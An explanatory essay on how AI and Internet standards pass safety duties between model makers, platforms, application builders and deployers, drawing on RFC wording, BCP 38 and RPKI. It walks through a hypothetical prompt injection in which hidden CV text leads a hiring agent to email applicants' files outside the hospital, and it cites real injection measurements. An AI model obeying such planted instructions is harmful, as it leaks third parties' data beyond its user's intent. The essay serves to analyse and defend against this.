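# How technical standards divide safety responsibility between AI model makers, platforms and deployers

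## The parties in an AI supply chain and what a standard can require of them

An AI supply chain is the network of organisations that build, host, connect and use AI systems. Few AI products come from a single company. One firm trains a model, another runs it on its servers, a third writes software around it, and a hospital, bank or school uses the result. Technical standards describe how these parts fit together. Many also contain safety rules, which they often leave to the organisation at the end of the chain to apply.

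In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 large model companies and identified about 9,700 organisations by extracting business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. The count is uncertain because it falls to about 4,500 without the names that hardly recur, and because private deals may not appear in public documents. They describe a network more than a chain, because firms have several roles at once. OpenAI, for example, does research, supplies models to others and runs its own chatbot. As Cen and colleagues point out, specialisation makes the industry more efficient, but it also fragments responsibility for what many organisations produce jointly.

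### Four roles and one example

Four roles describe most AI supply chains. The *model maker* trains an AI model and releases it or sells access to it. A *platform* hosts, distributes or connects models, tools or applications. The *application builder* combines a model with other software into a usable system. The *deployer* uses that system under its own authority and for its own purposes. Other documents use different names for these roles. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) calls the model maker a "model provider", while the EU AI Act gives "provider" its own legal definition.

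In a hypothetical case, a hospital group recruits staff with an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by calling tools and services with limited human direction. The agent reads applications, ranks candidates and writes to them. Four companies supply the agent's parts, and the hospital group is the deployer.

| Party | Role | What it controls | What it cannot easily see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that trained the model | Model maker | Training, safety tests, published warnings about weaknesses | Which files and tools customers attach to the model |
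| Company that runs the model on its servers | Platform | Access to the model, separation between customers | Whether a given email makes sense for a hospital |
| Company that wrote the recruitment software | Application builder | How the text of a CV reaches the model, which actions the agent may take | The model's training and inner workings |
| Company that makes the mailbox connector | Platform | How a request from the agent becomes an email | Why the agent made the request |
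| Hospital group | Deployer | Which mailbox and files the agent can reach, who reviews its work | Most of what happens inside the four products |

One applicant's CV contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send the other applicants' files to an outside address. A recruiter who opens the CV sees nothing unusual, but the recruitment software extracts all the text and passes it to the model. The model then produces a request to the connector to send the files. The connector checks that the agent has permission to use the mailbox, which it has, and the files leave the hospital without any component malfunctioning in the ordinary sense.

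### Prompt injection

In this attack, called prompt injection, someone places instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them instead of its user's. It resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data in separate channels, but language models have no such separation. In December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that the usual defences try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not inherently have one. The agency preferred to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can persuade to use privileges the outsider lacks. Here, the agent has access to a mailbox that the applicant cannot reach. The NCSC thinks the risk may never go away entirely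 and, The Record reported, wants organisations to manage it through careful design, building and operation. No single company does all three, so the work falls to several.

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged 2,030 of them, about 1%, for hidden text. In more than 90% of the flagged CVs, the hidden text only added material that might impress an automated screen, such as a list of skills. The rest contained explicit commands to the model. The true share could be lower than 1%, because manual checks suggest that about 14% of the flags were false alarms. It could also be higher. The checks found no missed cases among 100 unflagged CVs, but a sample that small cannot exclude a miss rate of 1% or 2%, which would double or triple the total.

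These applicants wanted a better ranking, and some may not have known what their CV template contained. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* says that the team deliberately did not test whether the hidden instructions worked. The method of hiding text in the hospital case comes from real CVs, but the theft is an extrapolation from that evidence to an agent that can send mail.

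How often such an instruction succeeds depends on the model and its setting. For Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, the technology site VentureBeat reported no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. A later model, Claude Opus 5, did far better. The Decoder, another technology site, reports a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, and of 2.0% after 15 attempts on a test by the security firm Gray Swan, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The model maker is responsible for improvements between models, but the application builder is more responsible for the difference between a coding tool and a graphical interface, because the builder chooses the setting.

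The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group that works under the standards organisation OASIS. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) divides responsibility for an example incident in which a customer chatbot leaks personal data after a prompt injection. The model maker is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting its known weaknesses. The platform is accountable for the isolation that limits the damage, and the application builder for input checks and limits on what data the chatbot can reach. The deployer has to classify its data, decide what the chatbot may access, and keep an incident plan. CoSAI's principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party.

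### What a technical standard is and who writes one

A technical standard is a document that describes an agreed way of doing something precisely enough that different people can do it the same way. It may specify a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages between machines. It may also be a test method, a code of practice or, as ISO's *Consumers and Standards* explains, a management-system standard, which covers how an organisation runs its processes. A standard's normative requirements are the sentences that anyone claiming to conform must satisfy, and words such as MUST and SHOULD mark how strict each one is.

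Different kinds of organizations write the documents that matter for AI. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the Internet's protocols. Its participants volunteer as individuals and decide by rough consensus and experience with working software. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes specifications for the web. It publishes several types of document but says that only those with the status of Recommendation are standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a non-governmental body in Geneva that draws experts from more than 170 member countries, according to iTeh's *ISO/CASCO*. It publishes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission, which is why they are labelled ISO/IEC.

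The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) is a membership association and one of three bodies that the EU recognises as writers of European standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of the US Department of Commerce but is not a regulator, and organisations adopt its AI risk framework voluntarily. The Linux Foundation is a nonprofit that houses open-source software projects. In December 2025 it formed the Agentic AI Foundation to hold projects including the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard that the hospital's agent would probably use to reach its mailbox. The new foundation's top tier of members includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025), so some of the firms that pay for the protocol's upkeep are also model makers and platforms.

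These bodies cannot fine a company for ignoring their documents or take its product off the market. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) defines a standard as a description for those who choose to follow it, and rules out any attempt by the IETF to mandate its use or "police its usage". The title of *There Are No Standards Police* (Nottingham, 2024) comes from IETF participants' stock reply to newcomers who expect some punishment for breaking a requirement.

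He also defends voluntary adoption. For every standard as successful as HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, hundreds have found no users, but these failures do little harm because nobody has to adopt them. If a committee could force a design on everyone, companies and governments would fight much harder to control the committee. This is a good argument for protocols, but it is weaker for a safety rule, whose benefit may go to people with no say in adopting it, such as the other applicants to the hospital.

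### What can make a voluntary standard bind

Something outside the standard has to make companies follow it. The hospital can write a standard into its contract with the application builder, who is then liable for departing from it as for any other breach of contract. Governments can do the same on a larger scale when they buy products. Nottingham notes that they have long encouraged voluntary standards through their purchasing policies, and a supplier that wants public customers has reason to comply. A law can also refer to a standard, or treat conformity with it as evidence of compliance. Many legal rules on accessibility are now based on work that W3C began years before regulators took an interest. Finally, a company can refuse to deal with products that do not conform. Website owners follow the standards that browsers follow because otherwise visitors could not use their sites.

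The last of these, the pressure to interoperate, works best where breaking the standard breaks the product. If the mailbox connector garbles its messages, nothing arrives and somebody repairs it the same day. If it sends attachments without asking anyone for confirmation, it still works, and faster than a connector that asks. The pressure that made the Internet's protocols nearly universal therefore does much less for safety rules, even when the same document contains both. A platform could still refuse connectors that skip the confirmation step, but it would have to check for them actively.

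CoSAI's framework also depends on outside enforcement. It sets no consequences for a party that fails to do its part, and leaves those to regulation, contracts and each organisation's own policy.

Whatever makes a standard binding, someone has to check whether a product meets it, which is called conformity assessment. ISO describes this as demonstrating whether a product, service, process, system or person meets the relevant requirements, which may come from a standard, a regulation or a contract. A laboratory can test the product, an inspector can check it at intervals, and an independent body can certify it, which means giving written assurance that it meets the requirements. For some purposes the maker may assess its own product. ISO does not certify anything itself and refers those who ask to outside certification bodies. An assessor checks the product only against the requirements in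 the document, so a certificate covers only the duties written into the standard. It also matters whether the certificate is for a product or a management system. A certificate for the application builder's management system is evidence about the builder's procedures, but it is little evidence of what the agent will do with a poisoned CV.

### Four kinds of gap

A safety duty can fail along this chain in four ways, which need different fixes. For example, clearer wording helps when nobody holds the duty, but not when nobody checks whether it is met.

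An *unassigned duty* is one that no document gives to anyone. Suppose the model maker tests its model, the application builder tests its software with a dummy mailbox, and the connector company tests its connector with ordinary requests. All three have done their jobs, but testing the products together in the hospital's actual configuration is an unassigned duty unless a standard, contract or law requires someone to do it.

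A duty is *misplaced* when the party responsible for it lacks the knowledge or control to perform it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than model developers, although they adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) says that application builders send inputs to a model and receive outputs without necessarily having any insight into how it works. A rule would misplace a duty if it required a hospital to make its model resistant to prompt injection when the hospital cannot retrain the model.

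Some duties can still reasonably fall on the deployer. The law firm Mintz (2026) advises employers to ask vendors how they defend against prompt injection, to give AI tools only the access they need, and to require confirmation before any sensitive action. A hospital can often limit access and require confirmation if the software allows it, and either measure could have stopped the leak. But the hospital will mostly have to trust what the vendor says about its defenses.

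A *mutually assumed duty* is one that each of two parties believes the other is carrying out. For example, when organisations first moved their systems to outside cloud providers, there was real confusion about whether the provider or the customer was responsible for a breach, according to Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026). The industry settled on a split in which the provider secures the infrastructure and the customer secures its own data, identities and configurations.

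AI has not reached that point, and CoSAI's text shows why it is difficult. Its description of roles gives the platform that supplies the agent's software framework primary responsibility for safety controls on tool use, and the application builder a supporting role. Its table for the application layer makes the application builder accountable for plugins and data connections, with the platform in support. Sending an email through the mailbox connector involves both tool use and a data connection, so both passages apply. A careful reader could probably reconcile them, but two companies working quickly could each rely on the passage that puts the main responsibility on the other.

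An *unchecked duty* is clearly assigned, but nobody checks that it is carried out. The hospital's contract might require the application builder to have a recruiter approve every outgoing attachment. An update then switches off the approval step, the recruiters welcome the change, and no one at the hospital tests the step again. Where agents act under human approval or supervision, CoSAI asks for quarterly tests of the mechanism that lets a person intervene, with documented results, but it is up to the organisation whether anyone reads them.

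All of these gaps can arise without a standard, from a careless contract or inattention. A well-written standard can close them by naming a responsible party and a test. But a standard can also create gaps if it leaves a safety rule to someone further along the chain who cannot carry it out or will never be asked about it. Do current AI standards create such gaps?

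## How the wording of a standard passes a safety duty on

Who is responsible for a precaution depends partly on how a standard is worded. Two standards can warn of the same danger and recommend the same precaution, yet a company that skips it may breach one and conform to the other, often because the standards differ in a single verb or its subject.

### The requirement words

*Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines the words MUST, SHOULD and MAY for RFCs, the documents that the IETF publishes. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD means that there may be valid reasons to ignore an item in particular circumstances, but anyone who does so has to understand and weigh the full implications first. MAY marks an item as optional, so one vendor can include it and another can leave it out, provided that their products still work together.

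Bradner asked authors to use these words sparingly, only when a rule is needed for products to interoperate or to limit behaviour that could cause harm. A safety rule is therefore a legitimate use of MUST. He also noted that the force of the words depends on the status of the document they appear in, so a MUST in an optional extension binds only those who adopt the extension.

Bradner (1997) wrote in RFC 2119 that the key words are "often" capitalised, which left readers unsure how to read a lower-case "must". Twenty years later, Leiba (2017), in *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words*, specified that the words have their special meanings only in capitals and are otherwise ordinary English. A sentence without the capitalised words can still be a requirement, because, as Leiba adds, a lot of normative text uses none of them. Readers then have to judge from context whether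 a sentence is a requirement, and two companies may judge differently.

Under ISO's drafting rules, a lower-case "shall" states a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. ETSI uses the same verbs, and its *Modal verbs terminology* bars "must" except in direct citation. ISO's "should" is a little weaker than the IETF's because it only presents a course of action as particularly suitable, whereas Bradner's definition for the IETF requires anyone who departs from the recommendation to weigh the consequences first.

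### Five drafting devices

A committee can pass a duty on in at least five ways, and the rules for email contain an example of each. SMTP is the protocol that carries mail between servers, including any mail the hospital's agent sends. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) reprints the security section of the 2001 version of SMTP and adds comments.

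Drafters can pass on a safety duty by choosing whom a sentence addresses. EXPN is a command that asks a mail server for the members of a mailing list, and spammers used it to harvest addresses. According to the SMTP text, implementations (the software) SHOULD still support the command, but "sites SHOULD carefully evaluate the tradeoffs". The software maker keeps the feature in the product, and the organisation that runs the server is left to weigh the risk. The IETF's advice on filtering packets with forged source addresses likewise gives the work to network operators.

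Drafters can also make a rule less binding. An email standard says that software SHOULD NOT copy the full list of recipients into a message's header, because that would expose people who received a blind copy. The drafters admitted that programs often broke this rule and that nobody could enforce it, and added that the sender's system MAY send each blind copy as a separate message. Separate messages would protect the recipient even from software further along that breaks the rule, but sending them is entirely optional.

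A standard can also ask for a safety feature without requiring anyone to use it. People were hiding the origin of hostile mail by relaying it through strangers' servers, so under one email standard, mail software SHOULD be able to restrict relaying to known sources. The passage doesn't require sites to turn the restriction on.

A committee can declare a problem out of scope, as happened with forged senders in email. The SMTP specification acknowledges that SMTP cannot authenticate mail and that real security lies in methods such as digital signatures on the messages themselves. It then states that it "does not further address the authentication issues", so it mentions a remedy without requiring any party to supply it.

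Finally, a security section can describe a risk without requiring anything. Servers add lines to a message's header as they pass it on, and these lines can reveal the names of machines on a private network. Sites with special concerns about this "should be aware of it". Capitalising the "should" would hardly help, because an assessor cannot easily test whether an organisation was aware of something.

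The same section does contain absolute requirements, but they all concern how a server replies when its site has switched off the command for checking an address. The server MUST NOT reply as if it had checked. This example shows that a committee can write strict rules about the replies machines exchange while leaving most of the protection to the sites, but it comes from one protocol's security section and can't show how common the pattern is.

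### What the IETF asks of a security section

Every RFC has to include a section on security, and Rescorla and Korver wrote their guidelines because many of these sections were weak. Authors MUST state which attacks are out of scope and why, which the protocol is open to, and which it protects against. They have to consider at least eavesdropping, replay of old messages, the insertion, deletion or modification of messages, and an attacker who sits between the two parties. They MUST also identify ways of overloading the system. The guidelines also ask for a clear description of the risk that remains for users and operators once the protections are in place.

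These duties only require an author to describe security problems. Rescorla and Korver say that a protocol need not be immune to every attack. An author who openly lists unsolved problems has complied, and dealing with them falls to whoever reads the list. The IETF still has some power because it decides what to publish. According to the guidelines, its steering group will generally not approve a standards-track protocol that lacks strong authentication.

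The guidelines also assume that an attacker controls the network but has not compromised the computers at either end. Prompt injection fits this assumption badly. In the hospital case, nobody tampers with a message in transit, and the agent at one end uses its own valid permissions to carry out an outsider's instruction. A protocol could resist every attack on the minimum list and still deliver the stolen files. The guidelines call for "due diligence" in describing all foreseeable threats, so anyone writing an agent protocol today could hardly leave prompt injection out, but they would only have to describe it.

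### "Must implement" and "must use"

The IETF has been firmer about what software has to contain. At a meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts, in April 1995, its leaders asked participants whether standards should support the weak encryption that export rules then favoured. Participants overwhelmingly agreed to use the best security available, regardless of national policies. *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols* (Schiller, 2002) records how the IETF extended this into a rule that all its protocols must provide strong security. The RFC Editor's *BCP 61* page still lists the document as a Best Current Practice.

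Under its heading "MUST is for Implementors", Schiller says software makers must implement the security features, but he thinks it completely reasonable for the "end user" to switch them off. He uses the term loosely to include any deployer, even an entire enterprise. Some organisations run a protocol on a closed network where security is not an issue and encryption would slow the system down. Others need only part of the protection. Messages that open and close a building's heating vents probably need no secrecy, but they need authentication so that a stranger cannot change the temperature.

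This guarantees that a deployer who wants security can have it, but does little for one who has never heard of the setting. Schiller also observes that protocols meant for closed networks regularly end up on the Internet, and that by then it is too late to fix the design. This counts against leaving the choice entirely open, because a setting that somebody switched off years earlier for a closed network can cause the same trouble. Much therefore depends on whether the feature is on by default. Schiller does not say whether it should be, and writes of users disabling security in one paragraph and enabling it in the next.

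### The case for leaving duties to the ends

Engineers had a principled reason for this division of labour before 1995. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argued in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* that a network cannot completely provide certain functions, because only the applications at its ends know enough to perform them correctly.

The paper's main example is a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. A's disk may misread the file, software on either machine may garble it, a processor may make a momentary error, the network may lose or alter data, and either computer may crash midway. One remedy is to guard against errors at every step. The other is to store a checksum, a short value calculated from the file's contents, with the original. After the transfer, B reads the copy back from its own disk, recalculates the checksum and sends it to A. If the two values differ,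 the program repeats the transfer.

Suppose the network's operator now makes the network perfectly reliable. That removes one of the five threats, but the program still needs its checksum for the other four, and the checksum would have caught the network's errors anyway.

Saltzer and colleagues had seen data corrupted at MIT for lack of a final check. One network there verified data on every hop between gateways, but not while it sat inside a gateway. Application programmers assumed that the checks on each hop made transmission reliable. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it corrupted source files of an operating system. The files' owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

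The argument still allows for some reliability within the network. If the network loses one message in 100 at random, a file of 100 messages arrives whole about 37% of the time, and a file of 1,000 messages about once in 23,000 attempts. Making the network more reliable improves performance, but it does not replace the check at the end.

The end-to-end argument partly applies to the hospital. The connector company cannot know whether an email with 11 CVs attached is normal business, so any check it builds will be incomplete. But the argument shows only where a function can work properly, not whether the party there will perform it. Someone copying a file has a reason to check the copy because they want it to be intact. In the hospital's case, much of the harm from a leak falls on the job applicants, who control neither end of the connection.

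There are also three practical reasons to hand duties on. First, uses differ. Saltzer and colleagues point out that a telephone call tolerates damaged sound better than delay, while the reverse is true of a recorded message, so a network that always guaranteed perfect delivery would spoil the call by delaying it. Second, a standard has to be workable to be adopted. Rescorla and Korver note that mail servers could not realistically refuse all unauthenticated senders, because most senders were unauthenticated and email would have stopped working. Third, a committee cannot force deployers to comply, because, as Schiller says, no central authority provides security across the Internet.

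A standards body can write mandatory requirements even if it cannot enforce them. The IETF cannot compel software makers to follow its standards, but it still uses MUST in them, and a customer's contract can make those requirements binding.

### When the ends cannot do the job

The early Internet's users mostly trusted one another and understood their machines. In *Rethinking the design of the Internet*, Blumenthal and Clark (2001) asked what remained of the end-to-end argument, which Clark had helped write, once neither was true. They noted that the file-transfer example assumes two ends that cooperate willingly, while the Internet of 2001 had spammers and attackers at many of its ends. Following the argument also left ordinary consumers to install, configure and update the software on their own computers. A person with several devices would probably make a mistake on at least one, and a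 shared service that configured and protected them all could lower that risk.

Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues (2002), in *Tussle in Cyberspace*, added that the parties often want incompatible things. They called this conflict a "tussle" and advised engineers to design for choice, so that the outcome can differ from place to place. They conceded that choice can burden inexperienced users, who may need someone else to configure the product. They also argued that no design is neutral, because every mechanism limits what its users can choose. By the same reasoning, a committee that leaves a safety setting to deployers has made a decision about safety.

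They also worried about enforcement. They suggested requiring firewalls and similar devices to reveal any limits they impose on users, but admitted that without an obvious way to enforce this, it would be "a courtesy, not a real requirement".

Both groups kept the end-to-end argument. Blumenthal and Clark wanted to preserve the Internet's openness because it lets people introduce new applications without permission, and they often preferred legal or social remedies to new controls inside the network. Clark and colleagues called the argument "still valid and powerful" but said it needed a more complex statement. Blumenthal and Clark also observed that some ends are easier to hold to account than others. In a transaction between a bank and a customer, a regulator can impose rules on the bank because it is a lasting institution that is already used to audits. Duties can therefore stay at the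 ends if they fall on an end that somebody can find and inspect.

In an AI product, it is harder to say which party is the endpoint. In a later paper, *The end-to-end argument and application design*, Clark and Blumenthal pointed out that the 1984 model has only two parts, the communication system and "the rest", and does not directly address cases where the rest has its own structure. In the hospital's system, the rest includes a model maker, a platform, an application builder and a deployer, so "leave it to the endpoint" does not settle which of the four should act. Moors, in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, stresses trust as a criterion for placing a function. This criterion helps a little, because it rules out checks that depend on a party the people at risk have no reason to trust.

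### One rule in three wordings

MCP has consent rules of its own, but an invented standard for mailbox connectors shows the effect of wording more simply. Its authors want a person to approve any attachment before an agent sends it outside the organisation. They could write:

1. "A connector MUST NOT send an attachment outside the deployer's organisation until a person has approved it."
2. "A connector MUST offer an option to hold such attachments for approval. Deployers SHOULD turn this option on."
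3. In the security section: "Attachments can disclose personal data. Deployers should consider whether to require approval."

The applicants' files then leak, and no one has approved the message.

| Wording | If the connector had no approval step | If it had one and the hospital left it off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The connector company is in breach | The connector company is in breach, because its product still sent the files without approval |
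| 2 | The connector company is in breach | The hospital may be in breach, but this is hard to show |
| 3 | Nobody is in breach | Nobody is in breach |

Under the second wording, the hospital could answer that it had a valid reason, for instance that recruiters send hundreds of attachments a day. Bradner's definition requires it to have weighed the implications, but not to have kept a record of doing so. More fundamentally, a hospital has little reason to claim conformity with a connector standard, so the sentence about deployers may not bind anyone unless a contract or a law requires the hospital to follow the standard.

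The first wording is the strictest, but it places the duty on the wrong party. The recruiter would probably see the request for approval in the application builder's software, which would then send the connector a confirmation that a person had agreed. The connector cannot verify this confirmation, so its maker would be answerable for a fact that only the application builder can establish. A better draft would require the application builder to obtain the approval and the connector to reject any attachment that arrives without a record of it.

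The second wording is easier to fix. *You MUST/SHOULD/MAY be Joking (2008)*, a blog post by an author of several RFCs, recommends writing that someone MUST do a thing unless a stated condition holds, rather than using SHOULD without explanation. Here the standard could require the connector to arrive with approval switched on, and say that the deployer MUST leave it on unless the agent can write only to addresses on a list the deployer has approved. An assessor could check both the setting and the list. If the hospital's contract made the standard binding, the hospital could no longer defend switching off approval by saying that its recruiters were busy.

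## Internet security rules left to network operators and device makers

For decades, the Internet's engineers have left it to network operators and device makers to apply security rules. Researchers have measured the results for some of these rules, and they vary. About a quarter of tested networks still lack one security filter in at least part of the network, while a system of signed routes now stops many routing mistakes from spreading.

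### Forged sender addresses

Every packet of data on the Internet carries the sender's address and the destination's. Routers need only the destination address to deliver it, so a computer can give a false sender address, much as anyone can write a false return address on an envelope. Engineers call this spoofing.

Spoofing makes reflected flooding attacks possible. The attacker sends servers small requests that give the victim's address as the sender's, and the servers send much larger replies to the victim. If each 60-byte request draws a 3,000-byte reply, an attacker who can send one gigabit per second can direct 50 gigabits per second at the victim, who sees traffic only from the servers, not from the attacker. Luckie, Beverly and colleagues report in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* that a 2018 flood against GitHub, a site where programmers store code, reached 1.35 terabits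 per second.

The victim can do little to prevent this, but the attacker's network operator can, because it knows which addresses its customers use. *Network Ingress Filtering* (Ferguson and Senie, 2000), which the IETF published as Best Current Practice 38 (BCP 38), describes a suitable filter. In its example, a router serves a customer whose addresses all begin with 204.69.207. The router forwards a packet from that customer if the sender address is in that range and drops it otherwise. A customer can still forge a neighbour's address within the same range, and the filter does not stop floods from genuine addresses, but investigators can at least trace such attacks to the right network.

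Ferguson and Senie urged all Internet providers to install the filter, and wrote that every network administrator was responsible for not becoming the unwitting source of an attack. This assigned the duty to those best able to perform it, but network operators gain very little from installing the filter.

In *SAVing the Internet*, Lone, Korczyński and colleagues (2020) describe how the operator bears the cost of the filter while the rest of the Internet gets the benefit. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit of someone's action that falls on others and so does not factor into that person's decision.

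Suppose there are 1,000 identical networks, and the filter costs each of them $10,000 a year. A network without it lets out attacks that do $50,000 of damage a year, spread evenly over all 1,000 networks, including itself. An operator that installs the filter spends $10,000 to save its own network $50 and the others a total of $49,950. If nobody filters, each network loses $50,000 a year to attacks, which is $40,000 more than it would spend if everybody filtered. Yet each operator saves $9,950 a year by not filtering, whatever the others do.

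The numbers are invented, but they also show when operators might act. A network so large that it suffered more than a fifth of the damage would filter to protect itself. If more than 200 networks agreed to filter, every member would be better off, although each could still save money by secretly breaking the agreement.

### How many networks filter

The Spoofer project, run by the research centre CAIDA, has measured filtering since 2005. Volunteers install a program that sends packets with forged addresses to the project's servers. If a forged packet arrives, the volunteer's network did not block it. The figures below cover tests with IPv4, the older and still common type of address. They exclude computers behind a router that rewrites addresses, because such a router often hides the forgery. The latest figures come from CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing*, and the earlier ones from Luckie and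 colleagues.

| Period | Tested networks that let forged packets out, at least in part | Tested address blocks that did |
|---|---|---|
| One week in May 2006 | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Year to August 2019 | 30.5% | 14.9% |
| Year to November 2026 | 26.0% (202 of 777) | 15.3% |

The volunteers are not a random sample, and a network counts as open if even one of its tested blocks is open, so small differences between years mean little. But the results show no sign of steady improvement, even 26 years after the IETF published its advice.

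The externality cannot be the whole explanation, because many networks also lack filters that would protect themselves. Luckie and colleagues also tested whether networks block packets that arrive from outside but claim to come from inside, which threaten the receiving network. Of the networks tested over IPv4, 67% let such packets in somewhere, more than let forged packets out. Many operators lack the time or knowledge to maintain filters. Some believe they filter everywhere but have never checked. Routers do not generally come with the filter switched on, so each new piece of equipment can open a gap. Even the temporary networks at the Internet industry's own technical meetings often lacked the filter until somebody complained, and the same thing happened again a few months later.

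### Does it help to tell operators?

Between 2016 and December 2018, Luckie and colleagues sent 1,877 private emails to networks that had failed the test. In April 2018 they also began posting monthly reports to operators' regional mailing lists, naming the networks that had fixed the problem and those that had not. The repairs they detected rose from 10.6 a month to 21.5, and did not fall when the private emails stopped. They concluded that public naming had some effect on outbound filtering and that the private emails had no measurable effect. But the study had no control group, and the researchers could detect a repair only if a volunteer tested the same network again. The mailing-list posts also seem to have prompted operators to run the test themselves.

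A later trial was less encouraging. In *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators*, Lone, Frik and colleagues (2022) found 2,320 operators without full filtering and randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of several kinds of notice. The researchers emailed some operators directly, and for others they wrote to the national computer security team or posted to a public mailing list. They told some recipients that 75% of operators already filtered, and asked others to return the favour.

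After nearly five months, no type of notice had clearly led to more repairs than sending none. The best result, from the public mailing list in Brazil, had a p-value of 0.049, which the researchers reasonably attributed to chance because they had tested so many variants. Networks in the control group also improved, so the repairs in the earlier study might have happened without any emails. The measurements were noisy because a network could look repaired when the faulty device that had revealed the problem was merely switched off. A large effect should still have been visible, though a small one could have been missed.

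Voluntary pledges did not do much better. By August 2019, 159 organisations had promised to filter under MANRS, an industry code on routing security. In tests that members apparently ran on their own networks, only 11% failed. In tests that Luckie and colleagues thought visitors were more likely to have run, 25% of member networks failed, compared with 22% of networks in general. The researchers argue that the only likely way to reach the remaining operators is for equipment makers to sell routers with the filter already on.

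### Signed routes

Networks also have to announce to their neighbours which blocks of addresses they can reach, and the neighbours pass these announcements on. Nothing in the original system stops a network from announcing somebody else's addresses, whether by mistake or to intercept traffic.

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) addresses this in two steps. The holder of an address block signs a statement naming the network that may announce it. Other networks then compare the announcements they receive with these statements and reject any that conflict. A signed statement has no effect unless other networks check it, and announcements that no statement covers are still accepted.

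Signing is now common. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory, 2024) reported that signatures covered a majority of IPv4 routes for the first time. More recent counts vary. In October 2026, a report posted to RIPE's *routing-wg* mailing list found valid signatures for 595,484 of 1,083,516 blocks, or 55%, as seen from a router in Japan. The network company Hurricane Electric counted 66% in July, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026). China had been the largest holdout. According to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*, its signed share rose from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026 because the national registry published statements for the country's main providers.

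Few networks check route announcements against the signed statements that name which network may announce an address. To test this for *RoVista+*, Chung (2026) announced his own addresses, published a signed statement that named a different network, and recorded which networks could no longer reach those addresses. Of the 21,827 networks measured, 2,942 (13%) rejected the route or connected through a provider that did. Only 1,127 (5%) did the checking themselves.

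Signing and checking differ in who benefits and what can go wrong. Signing protects the signer's own addresses. It takes some work, and one of the 13 operators interviewed for Testart's *Removing Barriers to RPKI Adoption* (2026) blamed years of poor record keeping for the address blocks still unsigned. But APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) explains that the tools for signing are good and the risk is low, whereas operators put off checking because they fear dropping legitimate traffic. That fear has some basis. Li's *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* traces many of the routes that fail the check to leased addresses and opaque transit services, which suggests that many of them are not attacks.

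For years there was little point in signing if nobody checked, or in checking if nobody had signed. Doug Madory, an analyst at the network-monitoring company Kentik, told APNIC's podcast in 2025 that this changed around 2019 and 2020, when a handful of the largest carriers began rejecting invalid routes. Operators could use Kentik's software to see how much traffic they would lose by doing so, which was usually very little. This is his account, not the carriers', but it fits the invented example above. A large carrier keeps more of the benefit because more of the people a false route would mislead are its own customers. Others have followed, including the global carrier Sparkle, which began rejecting invalid routes in February 2026, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating*.

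Because so much traffic crosses the large carriers, their checks also protect networks that don't check routes themselves. Kentik finds that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the Internet. In September 2024 Brazil ordered its Internet providers to block Twitter, and one of them accidentally announced Twitter's addresses to neighbouring networks. The false route spread no further, and nobody outside Brazil lost access. Madory thinks the checks stopped it, though he concedes that it is hard to be certain.

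Large networks could make following the routing rule a condition of accepting another network's routes, because a false route is visible to everyone who receives it. They have no comparable way to enforce BCP 38. A forged packet usually looks like any other by the time it reaches a distant network, and nobody can reliably tell from outside whether a network filters forged packets.

Success has also been limited to the easier part of the problem. The check covers only the network named at the start of a route, and an attacker can copy that name. In August 2022, someone used this method on Amazon's addresses and stole about $235,000 from users of Celer Bridge, a cryptocurrency service, according to Ipregistry. A scheme to sign each step of the route has existed since 2017, but almost nobody uses it because every network along the route would have to bear the cost.

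### The Mirai botnet

In autumn 2016, a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of security cameras, video recorders and home routers. It contacted addresses at random and, when a device responded, tried about 60 common factory user names and passwords. Each captured device searched for more and could be ordered to flood a target with traffic. One flood, against Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for much of a day. Another hit the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who writes about computer crime. The security company Akamai had protected his site for free but, as Luckie and colleagues note, could no longer afford to.

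BCP 38 would have helped little, because the attackers had so many devices that they did not need to forge addresses. Giving each device a different password would have prevented most of the infections. Several companies could have made that happen, but each had plausible reasons not to.

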